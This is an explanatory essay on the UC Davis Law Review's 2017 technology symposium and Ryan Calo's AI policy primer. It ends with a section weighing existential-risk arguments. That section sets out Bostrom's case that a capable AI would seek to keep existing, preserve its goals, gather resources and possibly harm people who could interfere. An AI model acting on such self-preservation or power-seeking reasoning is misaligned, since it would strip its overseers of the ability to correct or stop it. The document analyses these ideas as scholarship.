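# The UC Davis Law Review on Technology and AI, Including Ryan Calo's AI Policy Primer

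## What is the UC Davis Law Review, and what did its 2017 technology symposium argue?

The UC Davis Law Review is the flagship journal of the UC Davis School of Law, a public law school in Northern California. A law review is a scholarly law journal, and in the United States law students usually choose and edit its contents. According to UC Davis School of Law's *Journals*, the students print one volume of five issues each academic year, maintain an online companion and hold an annual symposium, a conference whose papers the journal then publishes. The January 2017 symposium was about law and emerging technology. Its papers included Ryan Calo's "Artificial Intelligence Policy: A Primer and Roadmap", which surveys the policy questions that AI raises.

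### A journal that students run

The law school was founded in 1965, according to the dean in UC Davis School of Law's *Golden Anniversary*, an alumni magazine. The UC Davis Law Review publishes one volume a year and was celebrating its fiftieth in January 2017, so the first dates from the late 1960s. According to its submissions site, the journal ranks 23rd among general law journals in the United States.

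Students join the staff through a write-on, a competition that tests legal writing and editing. Second-year students serve as Members, who must each complete a Note or comment (a scholarly article of their own) and many hours of production work. Third-year students serve as Editors, with duties that vary by position. Both groups earn course credit.

Law professors write most of the articles, and students decide which ones to publish. *UCI's law review*, a UC Irvine article about the founding of a sister journal, calls law "unusual, and perhaps unique" among academic fields in this respect. The students also ask professors for manuscripts, as they did in an early 2016 letter, posted on the UC Davis School of Law faculty blog, announcing that submissions would soon open.

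The UC Davis Law Review requires authors to include a curriculum vitae and a cover letter (*For Authors*), so its editors can see who wrote a piece and where that person teaches. This is normal in the field. Anupam Chander (2017) notes in *Future-Proofing Law*, the introduction to the symposium papers, that few journals besides the Harvard Law Review and the Yale Law Journal require anonymous submissions.

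In peer review, the usual practice in the sciences and most of the humanities, an editor who is a scholar sends the manuscript to other specialists, often with the author's name removed, and relies on their reports about whether the argument and evidence are sound. Law students are rarely able to write such a report, so they check sources instead. At a typical American law review, they find the source cited in each footnote, confirm that it supports the sentence in the text, and correct the citation to match the Bluebook, the standard manual. This is a lot of work. Chander's 25-page introduction, for example, has 105 footnotes. Source checking is good at catching a misquoted statute, but it is much less likely to catch a mistaken claim about how a computer system works if a source supports it.

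Symposium papers don't compete for space. A conference needs speakers who together cover its theme, and it needs them months ahead, so the organisers choose the speakers first and get the papers later. In 2017 the organisers included Chander, then a professor at UC Davis, and two student symposium editors, Rachel Kane and Shree Sharma. Five speakers, including Chander, taught at the school. Publication in a symposium issue is therefore a sign that the organisers wanted to hear from the author, not that the paper was chosen over hundreds of others. At the event, authors received some of the criticism that referees would otherwise give. Panels had commentators, and several authors revised their papers afterwards. Julie Cohen of Georgetown, for example, thanks the participants for their comments.

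### The symposium and its question

The symposium "Future-Proofing Law: From rDNA to Robots" took place on 27 and 28 January 2017. Recombinant DNA, or rDNA, is DNA that scientists have spliced together from different sources. The programme, UC Davis Law Review's *Future-Proofing Law* (2017), listed sessions on synthetic biology, artificial intelligence, and virtual and augmented reality. The Knight Foundation was the main sponsor, with additional support from the law firm Fenwick & West. Chander also acknowledges a Google research award for related work.

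Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a justice of the California Supreme Court, gave a keynote on AI in government agencies. Mark Lemley of Stanford gave the other keynote, on virtual reality, and Ben Wizner of the American Civil Liberties Union lectured on state surveillance. Calo spoke on the first panel, which also included three papers on medical robots, machine learning and AI authorship. The journal published twenty-one symposium papers, counting Chander's introduction, with seven in the first issue of volume 51 and fourteen in the second, in December 2017. The first issue also included pieces on other subjects, such as pleading standards in patent suits.

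Chander opens with a disagreement from 2016, when the US Department of Commerce asked for comments on the Internet of Things (everyday objects with sensors and network connections). Privacy advocates wanted legal requirements straight away, while IBM advised waiting. People who favour early rules tend to appeal to the precautionary principle, the idea that regulators should foresee a risk and prevent it. Their opponents would rather learn from experience. Chander cites the legal scholar Jonathan Zittrain, who describes this approach as assuming that someone will be able to fix most problems later. Chander says that both camps need to prepare, without siding with either, and he draws ten principles for doing so from the papers.

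Several of the ten concern how old legal categories apply to new technology. A rule may fail to cover a new device, or a ban may cover one that nobody had in mind when writing it. Chander describes three ways to reduce the problem. A legislature can regulate what a product does rather than how it works. It can leave judges to decide after the fact, as American courts do with fair use in copyright. Or it can write a definition broad enough to cover successors, as Congress did when it defined the internet to include any protocol that later replaces the present one. Law also affects technology, because engineers design to the rules they expect, and companies can choose among countries whose rules differ.

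Other principles are about power. New technology often widens inequality, and digital technology makes surveillance easier. A third group is about knowledge. Buyers can't always see the risks, so a bad product may not lose sales. Outsiders misunderstand the technology, and promoters oversell it while withholding the data needed to test their claims. The last two pieces of advice are to plan for failure and to learn from history.

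Chander's best example is Starship Technologies, a startup with its operations centred in Estonia, which makes robots that deliver packages along the sidewalk. Starship lobbied states and cities for laws permitting the robots, and five states passed them in 2017. The five laws are very similar. They all cap the robot's speed at 10 miles per hour, require a human operator to monitor it, and limit its weight when empty. The weight limits mattered because Starship's robot weighed about 40 pounds and its competitors' robots weighed more.

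| State | Weight limit | Starship (about 40 lb) | Gita (70 lb) | Marble (over 80 lb) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virginia | 50 lb | Allowed | Too heavy | Too heavy |
| Florida | 80 lb | Allowed | Allowed | Too heavy |
| Idaho | 80 lb | Allowed | Allowed | Too heavy |
| Wisconsin | 80 lb | Allowed | Allowed | Too heavy |
| Ohio | 90 lb | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed if 90 lb or less |

Starship's robot qualified in all five states, the Gita in every state but Virginia, and Marble's robot in at most one. Chander treats Marble's robot as excluded from all five, but that is true of Ohio only if the robot weighed more than 90 pounds. The limits still favored Starship, and they had no obvious basis in safety. A Wisconsin legislator apparently arrived at 80 pounds by doubling the weight of Starship's robot. The chance to be the first Midwestern state with such a law was also a consideration in Wisconsin.

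The example is awkward for both sides of the debate over whether to regulate early or wait. These states acted early, which let the first company to arrive help set the terms. But waiting also had a drawback, since some existing sidewalk rules might have made every delivery robot illegal.

California's special regulations for autonomous vehicles show how an early rule can leave a gap. The statute defined autonomous vehicles as those able to drive without a human's active control or monitoring. Tesla argued that the regulations did not apply to its Autopilot software because it needed a human to monitor it. In May 2016, a Tesla driver died in a crash in Florida. Autopilot had been on for about 37.5 minutes of the 41-minute trip, and for about 37 of those minutes the car had not detected the driver's hands on the wheel. Drivers could therefore neglect, for most of a trip, the monitoring that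 kept the car outside California's definition.

Federal regulators later reported that Tesla crash rates fell 40 percent after the company installed Autosteer, the steering part of the system. Chander is sceptical, with reason. The figure compares cars with and without the software, regardless of whether drivers were using it, and other safety features may have arrived at the same time. According to an insurance industry study he cites, automatic emergency braking and collision warnings alone cut police-reported crashes by 39 percent when combined.

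### How much can existing law absorb?

Contributors to the symposium disagree on this question. Margot Kaminski (2017), in *Authorship, Disrupted*, is the most confident that existing law can cope. She argues that a feature of a technology causes legal trouble only where the law already makes that feature matter. For instance, robots' ability to injure people physically seems to upset the rules on liability for software, but only because American law had limited liability for harms done by information. Kaminski is rejecting the familiar story in which a technology arrives from outside and breaks the law, as Napster supposedly broke copyright law and Uber broke employment law. She is also partly arguing against Calo, whose earlier work on robots looked for the "essential qualities" of a technology that drive legal change.

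Kaminski's test case is a work that an AI system produces. Sometimes the software is a tool, like a paintbrush, and the person using it is the author. Buyers and sellers treated art made with Google's DeepDream image program this way, and the human artists kept the money. Sometimes the programmers have a claim to be co-authors. The hard case is what she calls emergence, when neither the programmer nor the user could have predicted the output. Copyright law could then name the programmer, the user, both, or nobody as the author. How the system was engineered doesn't settle that choice, which depends on what copyright is for.

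The First Amendment, which protects free speech in the United States, may lead to a different answer about the same machine. If its purpose is to protect the autonomy of human speakers, it leaves little room for AI speech, but if it mainly serves listeners, it covers AI speech rather easily. Kaminski concludes that technology very rarely stops the law from functioning, though it can force lawyers to go back to the reasons for a rule.

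Later events fit this account quite well. IAI's *Big Tech is wrong* reports that on 18 March 2025 a federal appeals court held that the Copyright Act requires a human author, and so refused to recognise a system called the Creativity Machine as one. The court based its decision on the statute, not on how creative the machine was. The free speech question remains unsettled, according to the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Of Slop and Swarms*, which asks whether the copyright approach could apply there too. Kaminski's forecast about the technology has held up less well. She thought an AI that operates independently of humans would in all likelihood never exist, but the Knight essay's hypothetical is an AI agent that runs a political campaign from a single broad instruction.

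Elizabeth Joh, of UC Davis, is less sure that old legal categories will fit new technology. Her paper is about security robots that could use deadly force. The closest comparison in the case law is the spring gun, a trap that a property owner rigs to shoot whoever trips it. Courts dislike spring guns because the traps can't distinguish a burglar from a lost child. Joh argues, in Chander's summary, that a security robot differs from a spring gun because it can distinguish one person from another. Whether that is an advantage depends on how the robot makes the distinction, and she notes that sorting people may itself be a problem. Replacing people with machines, she writes, raises questions "that may not easily fit into existing analogies". For example, a claim of self-defence normally depends on what a person reasonably believed about a threat, and it isn't obvious whose belief counts when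 a machine fires.

The issue was only partly speculative in 2017. Joh's earlier essay *Policing Police Robots* starts from an incident in Dallas where police used a robot armed with deadly force. Officers controlled that robot remotely and were improvising, since its makers had not designed it to hurt anyone. But police departments already owned hundreds of robots, mostly for bomb disposal, and Joh expected many to gain some independence.

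Whether a legal category fits a machine depends on what the machine does, and David Lehr and Paul Ohm (2017) argue in *Playing with the Data* that legal scholars have not looked at this closely enough. In machine learning, a computer system gets better at a task by finding patterns in data. Legal discussion tends to start with a finished system that makes a decision about someone. Lehr and Ohm want lawyers to study the whole workflow because, as Chander reports their view, both the harms and the possible remedies look different when they do.

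Suppose a hospital wants to predict which patients need extra care. A typical project starts by defining the problem. Patient charts don't record "need" directly, so the hospital might use future medical bills or emergency visits as a stand-in, and the two would favour different patients. Next, the team collects data. Gaps in the data affect the finished system. For example, Volvo's animal-detection system did not properly identify kangaroos at first because its training had not included animals that jump.

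Then someone cleans and reviews the data. Dropping every patient with an incomplete record may remove the people who see a doctor least. The team sets part of the data aside for testing and chooses a type of model, which affects how easily anyone can explain the results later. The computer then trains the model by adjusting it until its predictions match the known outcomes. In another symposium paper, I. Glenn Cohen and Harry Graver pass on a warning from medical researchers about overfitting, which happens when a model fits coincidences in the data and so appears more accurate than it will be in practice.

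The hospital deploys the system only after that, and a doctor then faces the question Cohen and Graver pose about whether to tell a patient that an algorithm weighed 10,000 variables. A law giving the patient a right to an explanation would apply at this point, long after the choice of what to predict, which may have mattered more.

Lehr and Ohm's advice assumes that better-informed lawyers can write better rules. Julie Cohen (2017), in *Law for the Platform Economy*, doubts that the existing regulatory system is capable of that. She writes about platforms, companies such as Amazon, Google and Uber whose systems control how other people find each other and do business. She argues that platforms replace markets rather than enter them. They are also very good at regulatory arbitrage, which Pollman (2019), in *Tech, Regulatory Arbitrage, and Limits*, defines as structuring one's activity to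 exploit gaps or differences in the law.

The simple kind works through definitions. Labour law applies to employers and taxi law to taxis, and Uber said it was neither because it was an information business. A court or legislature can deal with that by deciding that the label is wrong. Cohen thinks a second kind is much harder to fix because it comes from the way government divides up its work. Her example is net neutrality, the principle that networks should treat all content equally. The federal communications regulator had imposed it on companies that sell internet access. Its rules did not cover Facebook or Twitter, which also decide what people see, and no other agency had authority over all of these companies.

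The method of regulation also fails in some cases. Rules that make companies disclose information are based on the assumption that information is scarce, but on a platform there is far too much of it. Anti-discrimination agencies have to detect and prove bias, which gets harder when a complex algorithm uses data that reflects past inequality to make lending or hiring decisions.

Orly Lobel, a law professor whom both Cohen and Kaminski cite, takes a more favorable view of the same companies. In the abstract of her article "The Law of the Platform", which Competition Policy International carries, she concludes that their disruption of law is by default "a feature rather than a bug" of regulation's limits. The dispute is partly about whom the old rules protected. Lobel's position has some force where a taxi rule mostly protected incumbent taxi companies, but less where the rule gave workers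 a minimum wage.

Kaminski and Cohen agree that law shapes technology, but Kaminski is optimistic and Cohen pessimistic, largely because they study different institutions. Kaminski studies doctrines applied by judges, who must decide even the unfamiliar cases that come before them. Cohen studies agencies, which can act only within the powers that a legislature gave them, often decades earlier. The biology papers are closer to Cohen's view. Albert Lin describes how Oxitec avoided full approval of its genetically modified mosquito as a new animal drug by presenting the release as an investigational trial. Chander finds more optimism in Cuéllar's keynote, which recalls that earlier societies learned to manage new dangers in food and public health. Gary Marchant and Yvonne Stevens assume that some precautions will fail whatever the law says, and call for systems that can recover.

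Cohen also objects to the symposium's title. In his closing remarks, Chander had compared future-proofing to baby-proofing a house, and asked whether the point was to protect the baby from the house or the house from the baby. Cohen replies that baby-proofing changes the family, the products it buys and the risks it takes, and so changes both the baby and the house. She thinks law is changing in the same way, through the uncoordinated efforts of platform companies and their lawyers and lobbyists. If she is right, the law will change even if a legislature decides to wait and see.

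## Which policy questions does Calo's primer set out, and where do they stand now?

Calo (2017), in *Artificial Intelligence Policy*, describes himself as "a law professor with no formal training in AI", but he had hosted the first White House workshop on AI policy, sat on the first panel of Stanford's AI 100 study, and co-founded We Robot, a conference on robots and the law. He wrote the primer mainly for newcomers, whose numbers had suddenly grown. He found no congressional hearings on AI before 2016, when both chambers took up the subject within months of each other.

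Calo wrote the primer to raise questions without answering them, and calls it "a roadmap, not the road itself". He says in a footnote that he chose questions to which academics and policymakers had already paid sustained attention. The list is therefore a good record of what specialists were discussing in 2017, but a less reliable guide to anything they had missed.

### A set of techniques, and a word for managing them

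Calo treats AI as a set of techniques for approximating some part of human or animal cognition with a machine. Early researchers mostly tried to do this with symbols and logical rules. When the results disappointed them, they turned to narrower problems, such as playing chess or converting speech to text, and to methods that learn from data. Nearly all the techniques behind machine learning were decades old by 2017, but computers had become much faster and data far more plentiful. Calo counts as few as seven companies with enough computing power and data: Google, Facebook, IBM, Amazon, Microsoft, Apple and China's Baidu.

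This concentration helps explain why Calo insists on the word "policy", when many people in 2017 talked about AI ethics instead. He thinks ethics is vital but doubts that it can replace policymaking, partly because people disagree about what it requires. He writes that "both Kant and Bentham get to say 'should'", meaning that a philosopher of duty and a philosopher of consequences can each claim the word. Even if everyone agreed on ethical principles, nobody could enforce them. A company faces no fine for dropping a principle when it becomes inconvenient, which gives companies a reason to prefer principles to rules.

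Codes of ethics can also serve the people who write them. In the 1970s the US Department of Justice sued the National Society of Professional Engineers over a "canon of ethics" that prohibited certain bidding practices, and in the 1990s the Federal Trade Commission sued the society for restricting advertising. The government considered these rules restraints on trade. Calo wants people to look at who writes such codes and why, though he does not accuse AI companies of the same thing. The participants he dealt with at the Partnership on AI, a group whose board included both companies and civil society, had seemed sincere to him.

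Calo objects to "governance" because much of the academic writing on it assumes that authority will or should pass from the state to other bodies. This has partly happened with the internet, where non-profits such as ICANN, which coordinates domain names, do jobs that a government might have done. Calo fears that in AI the authority would pass to industry. He prefers "policy" because it keeps the final decision with the public and leaves open whether legislatures should pass new laws. In 2017 he thought a general AI statute might be unwise, but he wanted governments to start building expertise and studying AI's effects.

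A weakness in this argument is that only binding rules have the finality Calo values, and a government can also make nonbinding policy, as the US government did with AI safety in 2026.

### Fairness and force

Justice and equity was the most developed area of AI policy when Calo wrote. Some products work worse for some people than for others. One camera's software wrongly identified a Taiwanese-American blogger as blinking. A common cause is training data that contains too few people from one group. Unfairness can also come from how people choose a system's targets. Police used maps of predicted crime to decide where to patrol, which Calo says led to disproportionate harassment of African Americans. But they did not routinely predict which officers would use excessive force. Calo asks what counts as good practice in reducing bias, and whether antidiscrimination law, consumer protection or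 industry standards would get companies to adopt it.

Decisions about parole or prison sentences raise a further problem, because the law already entitles people to a certain process. Designers need to know what that process is for before they automate any of it. A neural network may find a correlation without identifying a cause, which could make it a poor basis for a warrant. Calo suspects that some things, such as an executive pardon, can't be mechanised. Accuracy is also part of fairness. Rolling a die to set a sentence would be transparent and unbiased, but nobody would think it fair. Yet researchers have found that making a system more transparent or less biased can make it less accurate.

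On the use of force, the central question is what "meaningful human control" over a decision to kill requires. Calo reports an international consensus on the phrase but no agreement on what it means. A person might only have to monitor the weapon, or might have to choose each target. It is also unclear whether the rule would cover purely defensive systems. Keeping a human in the loop would not settle who is responsible when something goes wrong. Calo cites the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish, who argues that an organisation may put a soldier in the loop mainly to absorb the blame.

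### How safe, and who checks?

Regulators set detailed safety requirements for commercial aircraft and food, but many robots had none in 2017. Some members of Congress proposed embracing driverless cars once they drove more safely than humans. Calo finds this standard inadequate because it doesn't specify whether the human drivers' cars have the latest safety features, whether driverless cars must be safer in all conditions or only on average, or how much safer they must be.

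In an invented example, human drivers have 10 reported crashes per million miles in clear weather and 40 in snow, and a tenth of all driving is in snow, so their average is 13. A driverless car with 5 crashes in clear weather and 60 in snow averages 10.5, so it is safer than humans overall but 50 percent more dangerous in snow. If automatic braking and collision warnings cut human crashes by 39 percent, the figure that Chander cites, the human average falls to about 8, which is lower than the driverless car's. A regulator could approve or reject this car on the same evidence, depending on which comparison it chose, and it would still have to make that choice if better engineering changed the numbers.

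Once a threshold is set, someone has to verify that systems meet it. Calo separates who does the testing (a government agency, an independent certifier or the company itself) from how they do it, which might involve simulation or deliberately introducing faults. He also points out that systems can be dangerous without physically touching anyone. For example, high-speed trading algorithms can destabilise a stock market.

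A related question is how to certify AI systems. Society lets an autopilot fly an aircraft without a human pilot's training because it has shown what it can do under supervision. That approach is harder to apply to a surgical robot whose whole value lies in skills that nobody present has. The last issue under this heading is cybersecurity, since AI can attack networks as well as defend them. AI agents did both without human help at a 2016 contest held by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency.

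That last concern has since become a main reason for testing AI models. In June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order that let companies give national security agencies early access to their most cyber-capable systems. According to Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026), participation was voluntary and the government gained no power to approve or block a release. The government kept the framework for these reviews confidential, and in September a coalition letter published by ARI (2026), an advocacy group, urged the president to release it.

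The White House then asked for broader promises. On 29 September 2026 Trump published the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six American companies had signed. "Super intelligence" is the president's preferred name for AI in general, according to Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) in *AISN #83*. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports that the companies accepted four layers of oversight, including internal and external audits and board scrutiny, and that the White House was considering whether to make the accord binding. In *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, Basu (2026) summarizes the terms more critically as "press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves".

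The accord had no deadlines until 3 December, when the White House announced some after meeting SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic. Each company is to form an internal safety team and hire an external auditor by the end of 2026. By 31 January 2027 each should have minimum internal standards for its safety controls, and will aim to have an independent committee of its board review its compliance. The controls are partly meant to stop models from getting into computer systems in unexpected ways, according to a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post, *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. Stan (2026) notes in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* that the pledges remain voluntary and that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

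In Calo's terms, this arrangement falls between independent certification and self-certification. An outsider does the checking, but the company hires the outsider and the standards are internal. None of the announced deadlines concerns a test method or a pass mark, so his questions about how to test and how safe is safe enough remain open. A dated promise to the White House is easier to check than a code of ethics, and breaking it might embarrass a company, but that is not the kind of penalty Calo had in mind. Although a government wrote the accord, by his reasoning it isn't enough unless the government makes it binding.

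### What others can learn about you

The privacy questions differ from most of the others because they arise when AI works well. Calo writes that it can "derive the intimate from the available". With enough data about other people, AI can use facts that seem harmless, such as where someone ate lunch or what they bought at the grocery store, to guess whom that person loves or what they have done. He cites a 2012 news report that the retailer Target worked out a teenage girl was pregnant before her father knew. Consumers can't sensibly consent to sharing information if they have no idea what it will reveal.

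Calo also expected AI to strain two rules that limit citizens' privacy from the police. The Fourth Amendment protects Americans from unreasonable searches, and courts ask whether a person had a reasonable expectation of privacy. They have generally found no such expectation in what people do in public. Under the third-party doctrine, they have also found none in information that people give to a company, such as the numbers they dial. Calo pointed to a Supreme Court case, then pending, about phone location records.

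That case was Carpenter v. United States. Investigators had obtained four months of one suspect's location data, 12,898 points in all, without a warrant based on probable cause, according to the ACLU's *Carpenter v. United States*. In June 2018, six months after the primer appeared, the Court ruled 5–4 that this was a search. Police now need a warrant for such data in most circumstances, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Takes Fourth Amendment Case about Cell Phone Location Data* (2018).

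*Carpenter* dealt with records covering a long period. Eight years later, according to NC Criminal Law's *Supreme Court Rules that a Geofence Warrant Is a Search* (2026), the question was whether obtaining a few hours of data also counted as a search. In the U.S. Supreme Court's *Chatrie v. United States* (2026), police were looking for a man who had robbed a credit union in Virginia, and they got a warrant requiring Google to produce anonymised data on every phone within 150 metres during the hour around the robbery. Officers narrowed the list in stages until Google named three users, including Okello Chatrie.

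The U.S. Supreme Court held that obtaining Chatrie's location data from Google was a search. Google's Location History recorded a phone's position about every two minutes, to within around twenty metres, which made it more revealing than the records in Carpenter. The Court rejected the government's arguments that data covering a short period shouldn't count as a search and that Chatrie had given up his privacy by letting Google collect it.

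The 6–3 ruling does not ban police from using location histories, as Macdonald (2026) notes in *The Supreme Court just limited police access to your phone's location trail*. The police in Chatrie had a warrant, and the justices sent the case back to the appeals court to decide whether it was reasonable, according to the Wisconsin State Public Defender's *SCOTUS holds that cell phone user has reasonable expectation of privacy* (2026).

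Calo was right about the direction of the law, but the two decisions cover only part of his concern. Both depend on how much location data reveals, and the Court distinguished it from phone numbers and bank records. A shopping history looks more like a bank record, so the rule might not cover police who use AI to infer something intimate from it. Calo also raises the harder case of software that looks through everyone's data but reports only crimes. The government might argue that this isn't a search, because the Court has held that nobody has a reasonable expectation of privacy in contraband, such as illegal drugs. Calo asks whether, even if the software made no mistakes, people want to live under perfect enforcement.

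### Who has the data

Calo uses the term "data parity" for the question of how firms and researchers without vast data can get fair access to it. Drawing on work by the legal scholar Amanda Levendowski, he says that anyone training a machine learning system can build a dataset, buy one, or use easily available material, such as public domain works. Building and buying are mostly options for large institutions, and the easily available material may be biased. He expects small firms to struggle, university labs to fall behind, and researchers to leave for industry, where profit-driven companies will set the goals of their work.

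Calo treats big companies' control of data as a privacy question, although it resembles a competition problem, because privacy limits the acceptable solutions. The simplest remedy would be to make these companies share their data, but the data is about people who never agreed to that. Companies already cite their customers' privacy when they refuse access. That reason is sometimes valid, but it can also be an excuse, so Calo advises scepticism about any industry code of ethics that contains a loosely worded privacy principle.

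Calo hopes that technical methods can ease the conflict between privacy and access to data. Differential privacy adds statistical noise so that results reveal little about any one person. Federated training lets a model learn from data that stays on people's devices. He thinks the hard part is giving companies a reason to use such methods to open up access.

The list of leading companies has changed more than Calo's argument suggests. Of the seven he named, only Google and Facebook (now Meta) were among the six at the White House in December 2026. OpenAI appears in the primer only in a footnote, as a "heavily funded but non-profit" effort to democratise AI, and Anthropic did not yet exist. Signing an accord doesn't measure a company's data or ability, and Amazon and Microsoft remain enormous. Still, newcomers could evidently become leading companies, though this offers little reassurance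 to university labs without that kind of funding.

### Jobs and taxes

People have worried about machines taking jobs since the Industrial Revolution. Calo reports that many thought AI would be different because it might replace workers much faster and leave very few sectors untouched. His example is the truck driver, whose job self-driving vehicles could eliminate or transform. Retraining and temporary unemployment benefits are less useful if other jobs are disappearing too. Some of the people he cites therefore wanted a universal basic income, while others expected new jobs to replace the old ones. The central question is how governments should measure and manage the disruption. Calo openly sides only with those who wanted better data.

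The data is still not good enough to show whether AI is putting people out of work. Employment studies published in 2026 give mixed evidence, so a government acting on them would have to choose a policy without knowing how large the problem is.

Less work for people could also mean less income tax revenue. In 1984 the US Treasury responded to a suggestion that robots should pay tax by observing that "inanimate objects are not required to file income tax returns". Bill Gates has said that robots should pay tax, while critics reply that this would be a tax on innovation. Calo doesn't take a side, but he points out that a government that relies on taxing wages needs another source of revenue if wages shrink.

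### Questions that cut across the five areas

The primer then briefly discusses four problems that come up in every area, one of which is expertise. Calo rejects the common complaint that law is always too slow for technology. The Federal Trade Commission, for example, has kept up well because it enforces a general ban on unfair and deceptive practices, whatever the technology. He is more concerned that governments employ too few people who understand AI, and so must either trust companies' self-interested advice or do nothing. Possible remedies include a federal robotics commission, a revived Office of Technology Assessment to advise Congress, or technical staff in every branch.

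Governments also influence AI through spending. They can fund research into its social effects as well as the technology itself, and as large customers they can demand privacy and security in what they buy. Accountability is harder, because outsiders often can't examine a proprietary system. Trade secret law, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act and the copyright rules against bypassing digital locks may all hinder them. Calo notes that a defendant in Wisconsin could challenge the risk score that a court used in sentencing, but not the algorithm that produced it.

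The last problem is how people picture AI. American films have shown robots as villains for decades, and people respond socially even to simple assistants such as Siri and Alexa. A company could exploit that response when selling to children. Calo thinks officials have a duty to understand the technology accurately, and perhaps to help the public understand it too. This leads into the primer's final part, on existential risk.

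### What the list leaves out

Calo admits that his inventory does not systematically review how AI challenges existing legal doctrine. He gives free speech and intellectual property as examples of what it leaves out, since AI can produce content that no person wrote. He mostly avoids particular laws on purpose because he wants policymakers to think about strategy, and Kaminski's paper for the same symposium covers both examples. But the gap matters to anyone who used the primer alone to prepare for the next decade, because it has only one sentence on the authorship question that the federal appeals court decided in 2025. Calo works through doctrine mainly in discussing the Fourth Amendment, where he picked out a rule that the Supreme Court limited within a year.

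## Does Calo's case against focusing on existential risk hold up?

The last part of the primer, "On the AI Apocalypse", is only a few pages long. Calo included it because readers who expect AI to end the human world may think that work on any other policy question is futile. He thought AI posed no existential threat "in anything like the foreseeable future", but he wrote that even a remote chance of extinction deserved some thought and that only time would tell who was right. He objected to giving the risk too much attention.

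Calo's main target was Nick Bostrom, a philosopher then at Oxford, whose 2014 book *Superintelligence* argues that people may build machines far more intelligent than themselves and fail to control them. Calo considers whether AI might cause human extinction on purpose, by accident while pursuing some arbitrary goal, or because people use it as a weapon. He makes five arguments against focusing on these possibilities. The one about technology is less convincing now than when he made it, but capable people still defend the other four.

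### Is there a path to broad intelligence?

Calo wrote in 2017 that nothing in AI research pointed the way to modelling "even the intelligence of a lower mammal in full". A chess program could beat any human at chess but do nothing else. Mary-Anne Williams, an Australian computer scientist, had told him that after decades of research robots were about as smart as insects. He also reported that mainstream researchers thought they were hundreds of years from understanding how to build a machine that could form an intent to harm.

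The best reply to Calo's argument is the progress AI has made since then. Clark (2026), a co-founder of Anthropic, lists some of the milestones in the newsletter *Import AI 458*. AI passed a bar exam test in March 2023, reached silver-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2024 and gold in 2025, and has since helped write new proofs and found unknown flaws in software. Clark has a commercial interest in this account, but the achievements are public. They all rest on a common underlying technology, which is what matters most for Calo's argument.

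The words "in full" make Calo's claim partly defensible. A rat can find food, escape a cat and raise its young, and no AI system does all of that. But an AI system can be dangerous without being able to do everything a rat can.

The claim about hundreds of years was doubtful even in 2017. Katja Grace and colleagues had surveyed machine learning researchers in 2016, and the combined forecast was a 50 percent chance that machines would outperform humans at every task within 45 years. The same researchers gave much later dates when asked about automating every occupation, so neither estimate deserves much weight. The median respondent also put the chance of an outcome as bad as human extinction at 5 percent.

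Calo also cited the roboticist Rodney Brooks's observation that the people raising the alarm didn't work in AI. In a footnote, Calo conceded that a "handful" of AI experts shared the fear, including Stuart Russell of Berkeley.

That handful has grown. Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real and what should we do about them* describes a March 2023 open letter that asked AI labs to pause their largest experiments. Two months later, hundreds of people signed a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The signatories included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who shared computing's Turing Award with Yann LeCun, one of the sceptics Calo relies on.

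Calo replied to that statement in a 2023 opinion piece for the magazine Undark. He accepted that many people building AI were now warning of the danger and that most were sincere. But he still considered the risk low because he saw no obvious path from models that predict the next word or pixel to an AI that had hostile intent or could escape every effort to contain it. This claim is narrower than the primer's, which also ruled out a path to broad intelligence.

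Calo also suggested that the warnings served the industry. Talking about a hypothetical threat costs companies less than fixing present harms, and "doomsaying is great marketing" because it makes the product sound powerful. Both motives are plausible. But Calo discounted the worriers for being outsiders in 2017 and for being insiders in 2023. A fair test would give more weight to experts who have no company to promote, and some of them, such as Russell and Bengio, are worried too.

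Today's best-known academic sceptics rest their case on how slowly they expect people and organisations to change, rather than on AI's limits. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) call advanced AI a transformative technology and want evidence on the prospects for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems speed up the building of better ones. But they expect slow adaptation to limit how fast AI changes society.

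### Why would a machine want power?

Calo's second argument is that even a superintelligence would have no reason to seek world domination unless someone programmed it to. He borrows LeCun's remark that computers do not have testosterone.

Bostrom agrees with part of this. In *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), he warns against assuming that an artificial mind would have human drives. Such a mind might not care about status or revenge, but it also might not care about people. His orthogonality thesis is that more or less any level of intelligence, meaning skill at prediction, planning and finding means to an end, can go with more or less any final goal. A very intelligent system could therefore have no aim except to calculate the digits of pi.

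One objection is that a sufficiently intelligent being would recognise moral truths and act on them. Bostrom answers that his definition of intelligence doesn't include moral insight. He borrows the philosopher Derek Parfit's example of a man who cares about his future pain in the normal way except when it will fall on a Tuesday. The man may be irrational, but he could still be excellent at planning. In *General Purpose Intelligence*, Armstrong defends a narrower version of the thesis, that superintelligent agents with essentially arbitrary goals could exist.

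Bostrom's second idea, instrumental convergence, directly counters LeCun's argument. The idea is that some intermediate aims are useful for almost any final goal. An agent that wants something to happen next year has a reason to keep existing until then and to keep the same goal. It will usually do better with more knowledge, better technology and more resources. An agent can have these aims without hormones. Bostrom points out that people have no "drive" to fill out tax returns, yet most do because not doing so would interfere with things they want.

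Even a modest goal might not contain such an agent. Bostrom imagines one whose goal is to make exactly 32 paperclips. After making them, it could use extra resources to check the count repeatedly. Each check would be less useful than the last, but the agent would have no reason to stop if it gave up nothing else it valued by continuing. It might also have reason to harm humans, since they are made of usable material and could interfere.

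These arguments refute the claim that a superintelligence would have no reason to seek power, but they don't show how likely anyone is to build one that seeks it. The orthogonality thesis is about which minds are possible, and Bostrom adds that an agent may not find expansion worthwhile if it lacks the technology to expand easily or has equally powerful rivals. The likelihood depends largely on what goals training produces. Calo's phrase "programmed into the system" is misleading, since training can leave a machine learning system with tendencies that nobody chose.

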